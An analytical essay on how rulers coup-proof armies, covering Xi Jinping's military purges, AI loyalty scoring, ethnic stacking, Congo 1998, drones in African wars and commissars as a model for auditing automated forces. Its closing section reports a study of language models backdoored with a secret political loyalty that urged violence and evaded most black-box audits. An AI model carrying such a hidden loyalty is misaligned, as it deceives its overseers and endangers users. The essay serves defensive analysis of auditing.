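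The party accused Zhang Youxia of disloyalty, forming "cliques and factions", and arranging promotions for bribes, according to Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*. State media said the cases of Zhang and Liu involved "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). In translation, Xinhua's October *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) claims that Xi's leadership has removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military".

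Xi's motives can only be inferred. In Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, says he thinks Xi is removing generals he considers disloyal, along with their subordinates, to eliminate Zhang's influence. In the same article, Victor Shih of the University of California, San Diego, points to bribery, because hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases pass through the commission each year. Khaama Press' *China's Record Party Purge* accepts that corruption is real but argues that the campaign is now mainly about loyalty before the 2027 party congress. Goldring, in *Purges*, writes that dictators purge to consolidate power, punish disloyalty or find scapegoats, and the first two motives fit China.

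If the sale of promotions was as widespread as the party itself suggests, investigators could have charged many officers, and the bribery charges would not explain why they chose these. There is no public evidence that any of the generals planned a coup. Sudduth's theory fits insofar as no one has struck back at Xi, but the campaign has not followed a simple pattern. Party leaders removed 35 Central Committee members in his first term, five in his second and 51 so far in his third, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*.

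The purges also show the limits of personal vetting. Zhang's family had known Xi's since the revolutionary era, and Xi himself had chosen many of the purged generals. The 16 included Zhong Shaojun, whose job in the commission was to be Xi's "eyes and ears", as Shih put it.

The commission's only remaining member besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, who ran the investigations. He spent decades as a political commissar and has little experience of command, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026). In August, acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts below the commission, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

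### Scoring loyalty with AI

The October communiqué calls for the party to get better at judging its members' "party spirit", or commitment to the party, but does not mention software. A ruler who wanted software for this could give it officers' messages, phone locations and family bank records. It might flag an officer whose wife buys a flat he can't afford, or three commanders who keep switching off their phones at the same time. It could also learn from past cases how plotters tend to behave and score every officer accordingly.

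The closest documented case to automated loyalty vetting of officers comes from an artificial intelligence institute in the Chinese city of Hefei. In July 2022 it posted a video about a system it said could measure how party members responded to political education, according to press reports at the time. The system analysed facial expressions and brain waves while people read party material, and the institute had tried it on 43 party members from its own staff. The institute deleted the post after it drew criticism. It published no evidence that the system worked. Even a working system would have measured attention and emotion during reading, which may have little to do with whether someone would join a coup.

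There is no public evidence that any army uses AI to score its officers' loyalty to a ruler, but governments have used software to check officials for corruption and security risks. In 2019 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which looked for corruption by comparing officials' records across more than 150 government databases. Authorities had tried it in 30 counties and cities and had caught 8,721 officials with it since 2012, but some local governments had switched it off. The United States automatically checks the criminal and financial records of people with security clearances, including military officers, to find security risks in general.

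### Ten plotters among 10,000 officers

Suppose that an army has 10,000 officers, of whom ten are plotting. A loyalty test catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags nine plotters and about 200 loyal officers, so only about 4.3% of the people it flags are plotters. Most of those flagged are loyal because plotters are so rare, even though the test is wrong about only a small share of loyal officers.

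| Test | Plotters flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Plotters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two independent tests like the first, and both must flag | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Plotters learn to hide, so the first test catches 30% | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |

A second loyalty test costs little to run and helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Two tests based on the same messages would not be independent, because an officer who jokes about the president in them would fail both.

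A court could not convict anyone on a 4.3% chance of guilt, but a frightened ruler might dismiss all 209 officers. He would lose 2% of his officers and remove nine out of ten plotters. The danger is how the remaining officers would react. If the army repeats the test every month and its mistakes are independent, about 21% of loyal officers will fail at least once a year. Suppose that failing is as bad for an officer as a failed coup, a loss of 3 in the earlier notation. Staying loyal then carries an expected loss of about 0.65 a year, and the minimum chance of success at which he would join a coup falls from 75% to 59%. In practice the same officers would tend to fail each time, so fewer would be in danger, but they would have a much stronger reason to plot.

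Surveillance may protect a ruler more by making officers afraid to talk than by identifying plotters. If officers believe that software monitors every message, plotters have to meet in person, which is slower and riskier. This works even if the software is bad at recognising plotters, as long as officers don't know that. It works less well against a small group that can easily talk in person, such as three engineers who share an office.

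Plotters also have the most reason to study the loyalty test. They can praise the ruler in their messages and leave their phones at home in a pattern that looks ordinary, while a loyal officer who grumbles about his pay looks less loyal than they do. Xi warned in January 2026 against "two-faced" officials who profess loyalty and ignore orders. Every officer who knows that a score decides his promotion will try to raise it, so the ruler will see higher scores whether or not officers have become more loyal.

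Automated loyalty vetting may mislead a ruler because of the data it is trained on. There are too few real plotters to train a system on, so its designers would probably have to use the records of past purges. The system would then flag people who resemble those the ruler suspected before. If some of those suspects were innocent, it would repeat his mistakes and appear to confirm them.

Whoever runs the system also gains power over everyone it scores. A security chief who can alter the scores could use them to get rid of the ruler's most loyal officers and then move against him. The ruler could have a second agency check the scores, but he would then have to trust that agency too.

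### Replacing models, operators and keys

An automated force could rotate its software, operators and signing keys on a schedule. Rotating operators should work much as rotating officers does, because operators also need to trust one another before they plot. It is also easier, since an operator can control machines in another city without moving. But a ruler who recruits his forty operators from among his relatives has few people to rotate, and they already know one another.

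Two copies of the same model will behave alike without personal ties or any communication between them, so moving copies between units achieves nothing. The army has to replace the model itself. An intruder who had spent months learning to deceive the old model would then have to start again with the new one.

Rotation is less helpful against a hidden loyalty built in by a supplier. In the earlier example, a palace guard with a single supplier had a 5% chance of being compromised. If three such suppliers take turns, the chance that the guard is compromised at some point rises to 14.3%, and a compromised supplier only has to wait for its turn. Keeping the schedule secret would not help much, since a supplier may be able to tell when its own model is in use, and a coup takes only a day or two.

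Changing the signing keys limits how long a stolen key is useful. If an army changes its keys every 30 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. But the machines have to learn the new public key from an update, and if the old key signs that update, the thief can sign a rival update that installs his own key. The usual solution is a separate master key that authorises new keys and otherwise stays offline. Keeping it offline gives thieves fewer chances to steal it, but whoever holds it can take over the whole fleet, and the army can't easily rotate it.

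## Ethnic favouritism and the choice between coup and civil war

A ruler who has to trust someone with a master key, or with the brigade nearest his palace, often picks a member of his own ethnic group. Ethnic stacking means filling the officer corps this way, or at least the units that matter most in a coup. It can protect him from his officers but make rebellion by excluded groups more likely. The evidence comes from human armies, mostly in Africa. Claims about what would change if machines replaced soldiers rest on argument, although African governments and rebels have fought with remotely piloted drones since 2020, which allows a partial check.

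### Why identity stands in for loyalty

A ruler cannot observe an officer's loyalty, but he can quickly find out where the officer's family lives and which language they speak. These facts are hard to fake, and they help predict what the officer would gain from a coup, because a new ruler from another group would probably give the best posts to his own people. The battalion commander in the earlier example joins a coup only if he puts its chance of success above 75%. If he expected to gain only 0.2 from it instead of 1, that threshold would rise to 94%.

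A soldier's relatives may also have jobs or land that depend on the ruler, and they can press him to stay loyal, as the Alawite sheikhs did with Rifaat al-Assad's soldiers in Syria.

Identity is an imperfect guide to loyalty. In 1979 Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema, the president of Equatorial Guinea. Once nearly all senior officers come from one group, the ruler can no longer use identity to tell which of them are loyal, and the trust between them makes plotting safer.

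### Officers who expect to be replaced

Stacking takes time, and the officers who are about to lose their posts can see it happening. Suppose the ten battalion commanders around a capital all come from outside the ruler's group, and he replaces them one by one with members of his group who would never join a coup. Each remaining outsider expects to lose something worth 1 if he does nothing, so the chance of success he needs before joining a coup falls from 75% to 50%. If the chance of success equals the share of battalions that back the coup, the plotters now need six battalions instead of eight. After the ruler has replaced four commanders, the six who are left are still enough to attempt a coup, but after he has replaced a fifth, too few remain.

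Kristen Harkness, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, has studied whether ethnic favouritism in African armies leads to coups. In *The ethnic army and the state*, Harkness (2016) notes that early comparisons between countries had found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups. She argues that the risk arises when a leader builds an ethnic army or dismantles one that a predecessor built. To test this, she used archives in Africa, Europe and the United States to collect data on the history of African militaries and on leaders' ethnic manipulation of them. In *Statistical Tests*, Harkness (2018) links coups to the building of ethnic armies where the officer corps was already diverse, and so contained many officers who stood to lose from the change.

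Kenya's only coup attempt happened while a leader was dismantling an ethnic army. Jomo Kenyatta had favoured his own group, the Kikuyu, and his successor Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, began to undo this by purging the high command. Harkness recounts in *When Soldiers Rebel* that Luo and Kikuyu junior officers seized Nairobi airport and the Voice of Kenya radio station in 1982, before loyal army units put the coup down.

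Her result has the same weakness as De Bruin's finding about new counterweights, since a leader who already fears a coup has more reason to stack the army. The Kenyan sequence is easier to interpret, because Moi inherited an army that someone else had stacked. It also suggests why such armies are bad for democracy. If voters elect a president from another group, the officers have good reason to stop him from taking office.

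### The coup–civil war trap

If stacking an army is dangerous, a ruler could instead share power with other groups. Philip Roessler, a political scientist who has worked mainly on Africa, explains why many do not. His argument has five steps:

1. Leaders from several groups take power together. Each has armed followers, and the state's institutions are too weak to hold any of them to a promise.
2. Each now has troops and access in the capital, so each could seize power from inside.
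3. Nobody can prove that he won't, so each places trusted men in key posts. The others take this for preparation, and everyone has a reason to strike first.
4. The ruler expels his strongest rival, along with the rival's group, which makes it harder for them to stage a coup.
5. The rival goes home with his followers and a grievance. The state has meanwhile lost the people who gave it information and influence in his region, so a rebellion becomes more likely.

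Cullen Hendrix of the University of Denver, writing about Roessler's 2016 book, calls the third step a commitment problem. Everyone might prefer to keep sharing power, but no one can credibly promise to.

The last step depends on brokers, people from a region who also belong to the regime. A broker who hears that young men have left for a training camp can offer their chief a road or a government job, and the chief may believe him. Without brokers, a weak state has little information about a region and little control over it (Bleck 2020, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*). In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir and his ally Ali Osman Taha feared that the network of Hassan al-Turabi, an Islamist leader who had helped them to power, would take over the government. When the regime split, it lost the brokers who had helped contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur, and a far larger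 one began there in 2003.

### How strong the evidence is

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, tested the idea with a dataset on which ethnic groups hold power in each country, and added his own data on the ethnicity of coup plotters and rebels in Africa. He found that excluding a group lowers the risk of a coup and raises the risk of civil war. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, those former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than they had been while in government.

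The 2016 book repeated the statistical work for 35 African countries and added interviews in Sudan, Congo and Rwanda.

The sixteenfold figure needs careful interpretation. Groups at the top of a government rarely rebel, partly because they can stage a coup instead, so the comparison is with a very low rate. Rulers also choose whom to purge, and some of those purged may already have been planning a revolt.

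Other research supports the trade-off but not the idea that frightened rulers always exclude rivals. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which covers 137 states from 1946 to 2013, argues that leaders who are less certain about the threats they face form larger coalitions, and that sharing power reduces the risk of rebellion while the risk of a coup persists. De Bruin (2024), in *Power Sharing and Coups d'état in Postconflict Settings*, uses Burundi and Guinea-Bissau to identify two reasons for the coup risk. Established officers and politicians may stage a coup to protect their status, and former rebels gain the resources and access to stage their own.

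A rough calculation shows why a ruler might choose civil war. Suppose that a rival group has a 1% chance each year of overthrowing him in a coup if he excludes it and 2.5% if he includes it. Suppose also that it has a 0.5% chance of starting a rebellion if included and, at sixteen times that rate, 8% if excluded. Only the sixteenfold ratio comes from the research, and the other figures are invented. If a rebellion overthrows him with probability *w*, exclusion is safer for him when

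1% + 8% × *w* < 2.5% + 0.5% × *w*

which means when *w* is below 20%.

| Chance that a rebellion overthrows the ruler (*w*) | Yearly risk of losing power if he shares it | Yearly risk if he excludes the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

Excluding rivals benefits a ruler who expects to survive a rebellion, but it does not benefit the country. Over ten years, the chance of at least one rebellion is about 57% with exclusion and 5% without it.

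### Congo, 1997–1998

In 1996 Rwanda, Uganda and other African states set out to overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, who had ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, for more than thirty years. Chemouni (2018), in *Book Review*, describes the alliance's core as liberation movements that had won power by fighting. They needed a Congolese leader and found Laurent-Désiré Kabila, an old rebel from Katanga in the south-east. But a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, directed the military operations. His forces marched more than 1,500 kilometres to the capital, Kinshasa, in seven months, and Kabila became president in May 1997.

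Kabarebe became chief of staff of the new Congolese army and kept a battalion of elite Rwandan troops in Kinshasa. Kabila relied increasingly on fellow Katangans, above all on his own group, the Baluba. Kabila and Kabarebe quarrelled over the restructuring of the army and over rebels crossing from Congo into Rwanda. By mid-1998 guards were routinely checking ministers for weapons at cabinet meetings. Roessler and Harry Verhoeven interviewed leading figures on both sides, and *How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa’s Deadliest War* (Wondo Omanyundu, 2017) reprints an extract from their book.

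In July Kabila dismissed Kabarebe and flew to Cuba. While he was away, a rumour spread that Kabarebe planned to shoot down his plane when he returned. Near midnight on 27 July, Congolese state television announced that the Rwandan military presence was over and gave foreign troops 48 hours to leave. Kabila had consulted only a few advisers. According to African Arguments' *Africa’s Great War Internal Dynamics*, he meant to catch the Rwandans off guard, and at first it worked. Kabarebe left the next day.

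On 2 August the army's best unit, the 10th Brigade, which was loyal to Kabarebe, rebelled in the east. Many of the other soldiers there had served Mobutu and had gone unpaid for months. They rallied to one of their own officers, Major Jean-Pierre Ondekane, who met no resistance in any town in the eastern region of Kivu. Refworld's *Congo at War*, a briefing written during the fighting, adds that the Rwandan officers had run the army and knew all its weak points.

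Kabarebe then commandeered four civilian aircraft and landed troops at Kitona, near the Atlantic coast and nearly 2,000 kilometres from the eastern front. They advanced on Kinshasa, and Kabila fled to Katanga. Angolan and Zimbabwean aircraft and armoured troops stopped the advance at the last minute. The war drew in nine governments and lasted until 2003. Estimates of the death toll, including deaths from disease and starvation, range from three to six million.

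This closely fits the trap. Each man had reason to think the other was about to strike, and Kabila moved first. Expelling Kabarebe probably prevented a coup in July and brought on a war in August. Kabila also lost the only man who had been able to calm the Banyamulenge, Congolese Tutsi soldiers from South Kivu. They had mutinied earlier in 1998 when the government tried to disperse them through the army.

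The ethnic part of the theory fits Kabila's case less well. His strongest rival was a foreign army, which could go home, regroup and return by air. Few excluded groups can do that. Rwanda and Uganda also had security and economic interests in Congo. Ethnic identity was a poor guide to loyalty too. Many Congolese Tutsi felt that Rwanda was using them, and some wanted to negotiate with their neighbours. Kabila and his colleagues nevertheless called on the public to lynch "Tutsi invaders", and people in Kinshasa killed those they took for rebels.

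### If machines did the enforcing

If Kabila's army had consisted of robots, lack of pay would not have led them to join Major Ondekane. But Kabarebe had been chief of staff, so he might have known the passwords and chosen the people who held the signing keys. Kabila's engineers would have had 48 hours to replace every password and key in a country two-thirds the size of western Europe. If they had missed one garrison, Kabarebe could have commanded it from Rwanda.

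Automation could change the power-sharing bargain at the start of the trap. A ruler could offer rivals ministries and money while keeping control of the machines, leaving them few troops to overthrow him with. This would make sharing power safer for him, but his rivals would gain less from it. Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that such bargains hold only when the ruling group and the rival group can both mobilise strongly, because each side keeps its word when the other could punish it for cheating. If only the ruler has machines, he can throw his partners out whenever he likes. If he and his partners divide the machines, each side has more reason to fear a first strike, since a drone attack takes minutes and doesn't require winning over a battalion.

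Automated forces also remove a practical limit on ethnic exclusion. A ruler from a small group has to recruit soldiers from groups he distrusts, as Saddam Hussein did when his guard grew too large to fill from his home town. If machines replace those soldiers, he has one less reason to keep the groups' leaders content.

Replacing the broker is harder, because he both informs and persuades. Phone records and drone cameras can show that forty men have gathered at a farm, but they may not show whether the men are rebels or wedding guests. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 villagers celebrating a Muslim festival at Tudun Biri, in northern Nigeria, because the army had misread the gathering. One phone call to someone in the village could have prevented it. Surveillance works less well where few people own phones or where software handles the local language badly. It also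 cannot win over a chief by offering him a job, as a broker can.

China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the best evidence that surveillance can make exclusion stable. From about 2016 the authorities combined checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and software that flagged people for investigation, and major attacks have been rare since. But they also hired tens of thousands of police, sent officials to stay in people's homes and detained about a million people. It is impossible to separate the software's effect from that of these other measures, which very few governments in Roessler's 35 countries could afford.

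### Stacking the engineers and the data

A ruler with an automated force can favour his own ethnic group when choosing its operators, maintainers and programmers, rather than its soldiers. If his group has too few programmers, he has to hire them from other groups in his country or from abroad. Foreigners may seem safer because they have no local following, but their company or government can call them home.

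The bias of a stacked force can also get into its software. If two groups of 100,000 people each include 1,000 rebels, and the police search 10% of the favoured group and 30% of the excluded one, they will find about 100 rebels in the first and 300 in the second. Software trained on these arrests will rate the excluded group as three times as dangerous and recommend the same pattern of searches the next year. Each year's arrests will then seem to confirm the rating. Deleting the ethnicity column does not solve this, because surnames, dialects and home districts reveal much the same information.

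Mistakes are deadlier when they involve target lists. In a headquarters stacked with the ruler's ethnic group, few people know the excluded region, so the staff are less likely to notice that a name on the list belongs to a schoolteacher, not a rebel. A soldier from the region might have refused to fire, or warned him. Killing him gives his relatives a reason to join the rebels.

### Cheap drones for the ruler or for the rebels

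One prediction is that automation makes exclusion stable and lets the ruler lose little by it. He no longer needs the excluded group's recruits, his machines win most battles, and rebels lose hope. In the calculation above, *w* would fall to a few per cent and exclusion would clearly be the better choice. The opposite prediction is that excluded groups get drones too. A small drone that can carry a grenade costs a few hundred dollars and needs only a pilot and a phone-sized screen. *w* would then rise, and rulers would have to share power again.

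Ethiopia is the closest African test. Tigrayans, about 6% of the population, had dominated the government and the army's senior ranks since 1991. After Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, he removed many of them from their posts, and their party withdrew to its home region, much as Roessler would expect. In November 2020 Tigrayan forces attacked the army's bases there. A year later they were advancing on the capital, Addis Ababa. By then the government had acquired armed drones, reportedly from Turkey, Iran and China, and used them against the Tigrayans' long supply lines. The Tigrayans retreated in December 2021 and signed a peace agreement in November 2022. The drones probably mattered a great deal, but the government had also recruited huge numbers of soldiers, and Eritrean troops fought on its side.

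This supports the first prediction for the capital, but later events do not support the claim about stability. In 2023 the Fano, militias from the Amhara region that had fought beside the army in Tigray, rebelled after the government moved to disband regional forces. They did so even though they had seen what drones did to the Tigrayans. The government used drones against them too, but the fighting was still going on two years later.

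In Mali, Turkish drones and Russian mercenaries helped the army recapture the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg rebels in November 2023. The government then appointed a Tuareg general, El Hadj Ag Gamou, as the region's governor, so it still wanted a Tuareg intermediary. In July 2024 Tuareg rebels and jihadists killed dozens of Russian fighters and Malian soldiers near the Algerian border. Both groups have since used small armed drones of their own.

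The clearest success for rebels with cheap drones came outside Africa. In late 2024 Syrian rebels used small attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose family had stacked the army with Alawites for half a century. His foreign allies were distracted and many of his soldiers would not fight, so the drones may have hastened a collapse that would have happened anyway.

Access to better drones depends on foreign support as well as price. The Rapid Support Forces in Sudan obtained long-range models because a foreign state supplied them, while the Fano had no comparable patron. Most governments can obtain the expensive drones that stopped an advance on Addis Ababa, but rebels can do so only if another government helps them.

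The African wars therefore suggest that drones lower *w* for a ruler but do little to make rebellion less likely. That would make exclusion more attractive to him and lead to longer wars far from the capital. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a handful of wars in which people still piloted the drones and other forces did much of the fighting.

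## Political commissars and the auditing of automated forces

Rulers who cannot judge an officer's loyalty from his family or record can assign someone to watch him. Communist parties did this throughout their armies by appointing political commissars. An automated force needs watching too, because a machine gives no sign of whose orders it will accept until someone gives them. The evidence on commissars comes from human armies, and researchers have searched for hidden loyalties in AI only in language models that controlled no weapons. Any account of auditors inside an automated army is therefore an inference.

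### Two signatures on every order

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 with few armed supporters and soon faced a civil war. Most of the trained officers available had served the tsar and had much to lose from communism. Leon Trotsky, who built the Red Army, hired tens of thousands of them anyway and put trusted party members beside them as commissars.

The political scientist Adam Casey describes how the commissar system worked in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*. Under "dual command", the commissar had to countersign the commander's orders. A secret policeman from the Special Department served alongside both men and looked for disloyalty. The party also recruited soldiers and officers, who met in party cells inside their units.

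The commissar reported to the army's political administration, which belonged to the party, and the secret policeman reported to his own service. The commander could not block their reports, and neither man depended on him for promotion.

Trotsky's rules of April 1918 allowed a commissar to hold back an order only if he had good reason to think it counter-revolutionary. If he merely thought an attack unwise, he had to let it go ahead and complain to his superiors. His signature on an order certified that it had an honest purpose, and the commander remained responsible for whether it made military sense.

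A brigade commander who wanted to march on the capital could try to persuade the commissar, who might report him, or arrest the commissar, which the secret policeman and the party cell would notice. Either way, he had to deal with several people who could contact the capital before his troops moved.

### The return to single command

Officers disliked the system, and it slowed decisions in battle. Soviet leaders changed the rules several times:

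| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 1918 | Commissars begin to countersign orders |
| From 1925 | Commanders who belong to the party gradually take sole command |
| May 1937 | Stalin restores commissars as his purge of the army begins |
| August 1940 | He restores single command after a costly war against Finland |
| July 1941 | Commissars return, weeks after Germany invades |
| October 1942 | Stalin abolishes dual command for good |

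After 1942 the political officer was the commander's deputy. He still ran political education and reported to the army's political administration, but the commander alone gave orders. Stalin could give up the countersignature without losing his informers because the secret police stayed in the ranks, where they remained until the Soviet Union collapsed.

China has kept a form of shared command. In each larger unit, the party committee makes the main decisions collectively, and a commander and a commissar of equal standing carry them out. The commissar is responsible for political work and usually serves as the committee's secretary. In an emergency, the two can act at once and report to the committee afterwards. Smaller units also have political officers, and every company has a party branch. The Central Military Commission, where Xi Jinping has the final say, is above them all.

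The commission has a department for political work and a separate body that investigates officers' conduct. PLA Daily (2021), the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), called on party organisations to tighten their screening for loyalty and give members regular "political check-ups". The stated aim was to extend the party's absolute leadership to every officer and soldier.

### Watchdogs or colleagues?

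Roman Kolkowicz argued in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967) that the party and the army were in permanent conflict. Officers wanted professional independence and a status of their own, and the party saw both as threats. The party loosened its controls when it needed the army and tightened them afterwards. In June 1957 the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, helped Nikita Khrushchev defeat his rivals in the party leadership. In October Khrushchev dismissed him, accusing him of weakening the party's work in the armed forces.

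Timothy Colton disagreed in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979). He studied the careers and daily work of political officers and concluded that the army had largely absorbed them. They helped commanders with discipline and morale, and their prospects depended on how well their unit did. In his view, the army stayed out of politics mainly because the party gave it most of what it wanted.

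The two men may disagree partly because they had different periods in mind. The commissars of 1918 were outsiders watching former enemies, while the political officers of the 1960s had spent their careers in uniform alongside men who were mostly party members. Soviet archives were also closed when both wrote.

A rough calculation shows how much the protection commissars provide depends on whether they side with their commanders. Suppose a plot needs eight battalions, and each battalion's commissar has an independent 20% chance of noticing the plot and reporting it. The plot then has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of staying secret. If half of the commissars would side with their commanders, the average chance of reporting it falls to 10%, and the plot's chance of staying secret rises to 43%.

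The statistical evidence favours the view that commissars did work as watchdogs. Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, studied dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found that political officers are very effective at preventing coup attempts but do little to defeat an attempt once it begins. They work alone in scattered units and report upwards, so they cannot gather to fight. De Bruin found nearly the opposite for counterweights, which make coups fail without reducing attempts.

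Mozambique, one of Matthews' examples, survived a coup attempt in 1975, the year of its independence, and introduced political officers in 1978. It then went more than 40 years without another attempt, despite a long civil war. But dictatorships with commissars usually also have a strong ruling party, which may discourage plots on its own, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### What the Soviet Union exported

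During the Cold War, the Soviet Union helped friendly governments set up the same institutions. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) compares all the dictatorships that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship lowered the risk that a regime would collapse, while American, French and British sponsorship made no measurable difference. Casey attributes this to coup prevention, because the Soviet Union imposed effective methods of it on its clients and the Western powers did not.

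American advisers tried to build armies like their own, professional and independent of politics. In a weak dictatorship, such an army was the ruler's most dangerous rival. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, put political allies in senior posts and built up a paramilitary force, which exasperated the Americans. Diem had reason to fear a coup. American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him in 1960, and his generals overthrew him in 1963 with American support.

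Soviet clients differed from Western ones in more than their commissars, which weakens the comparison. Some had come to power through their own revolutions, which tend to produce loyal armies, and several in Eastern Europe had Soviet troops on their territory. Casey replies that regimes without revolutionary origins also gained from Soviet methods. But the finding covers a whole package of measures, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the commissars.

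Commissars also do not protect a regime from every threat. In May 1989 senior Ethiopian generals tried to overthrow Mengistu Haile Mariam, a Soviet client, while he was flying to East Germany. The coup failed, but rebels drove him out two years later.

Few rulers can copy the system, because officers resist it. Casey identifies three ways to get it. A revolutionary movement can build its own army, a patron can impose the system, or a ruler can try it on an existing army and be lucky enough to survive the coup attempt that follows. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya survived such a coup attempt in 1975, and by the end of his rule the army could not reach its ammunition without permission from military intelligence. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana tried something similar, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

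Auditing could be easier to introduce in an automated force than in an existing army. A government that is buying its first robot brigade can require logs and inspections before anyone has a career in the brigade to defend. But the suppliers, and the generals who want to control the machines, would still have reasons to object.

### What an auditor would need

| What a commissar did | What an auditor would need | How plotters could defeat it |
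|---|---|---|
| Lived in the unit | A permanent place where engineers sign software and commanders issue orders | Show him a clean copy prepared for inspections |
| Read the orders | A complete log of orders, software versions and changes of password | Edit the log or leave things out |
| Reported to the party | A line to a body that neither the commander nor the supplier controls | Win over that body |
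| Withheld his signature | The power to stop an order or update before it reaches the machines | Use that power to disarm loyal units |

Commissars were effective partly because there were so many of them. In the earlier example, the plot had to get past eight and was unlikely to do so. If one software update controls all eight battalions, the plot has to get past only one auditor at the signing office. If that auditor has a 20% chance of noticing the plot, it has an 80% chance of staying secret. Auditors at each battalion would not help much, because they would see the machines only after the update had arrived. The government should therefore put most of its auditors where the software is written and signed, and give them time to examine each version.

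Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. One method is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short number calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If an engineer alters the entry for yesterday's order, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who receives the latest fingerprint every hour can then tell that someone has rewritten the log, but still cannot detect an order that nobody entered.

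An auditor's reports also have to arrive in time. A commissar who heard officers complaining in March could prevent a coup in May. An auditor who reads last week's log can likewise stop a plot that takes months of work on the software, but not one that needs only a stolen password and a single order. To stop the second kind, he has to intervene before the machines act, when he may have only seconds, and he cannot recall a drone that has already left without a radio link.

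This would make him more powerful than the commissars Matthews studied, who could warn of a coup but not resist one. Requiring him to co-sign certain orders would make his approval a technical lock, much like those on nuclear weapons, but it would also give plotters a strong reason to recruit him.

### What Chinese military writers propose

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has both a working commissar system and large plans for AI, so its writers have to consider how the two fit together. According to Kania (2020), they usually discuss "intelligentized" rather than autonomous weapons. As early as 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

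Chinese military publications consistently argue that human commanders must keep responsibility and make the final decisions, according to an article from the Royal Australian Air Force. They also treat the party's absolute control of the army as part of military ethics, so a weapon outside the party's control would be unethical for that reason alone. China told a United Nations forum in 2022 that it considered some autonomous weapons unacceptable, and one feature it listed was that nobody could stop them once they had started.

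These principles do not settle who controls the machines in a coup. Human control is different from party control, because the commander who makes the final decision is the person the commissar has to watch. A party committee can approve a plan the day before an attack, but it cannot meet to discuss every target that software finds in the next ten minutes. If the party wants both speed and control, it probably has to make its decisions earlier, which it could do by choosing the models, inspecting their training data, deciding who holds the passwords and setting the area where the machines may operate. Public accounts of Chinese military writing describe principles more than such procedures.

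NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that Chinese researchers hope AI will eventually help to command whole battles through a "command brain". They count political risk among the main obstacles, along with unreliable software and a lack of trustworthy data. Larry Wortzel, a retired American officer who studies China's military, writes in The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA's dual command structure and emphasis on political control will affect how it adopts AI. But he finds that Chinese authors writing about smaller-scale combat strongly advocate autonomous systems.

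China's existing political tests for AI concern civilian chatbots. Under requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, providers must keep at least 2,000 test questions on subjects that include threats to state power, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. Such a test can catch a chatbot that criticises the party, but would be much less likely to catch a model that always praises the party while secretly serving one general.

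### Searching a model for a hidden loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how hard it is to find a secret loyalty in a language model. They used versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each version secretly favoured one politician. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on that politician's behalf, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

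The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the triggering circumstances and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits of the models, in which the auditor could send messages and read the replies but could not look inside the model. They varied how much the auditor knew at the start and tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it. They collected 30 replies per model for each technique at each level of knowledge.

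| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Level 2: models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| Level 3: the circumstances that set this loyalty off | 0% |
| Level 4: the politician, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| Level 5: both | Not a fair test, since the auditor already has the answer |

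The best result, 17%, came from asking the middle-sized model directly. An automated auditor, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with the model, did no better. At the first four levels, it scored the loyal models about the same as untouched ones. At the fifth, it triggered the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. But the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so even a correct suspicion was hard to confirm.

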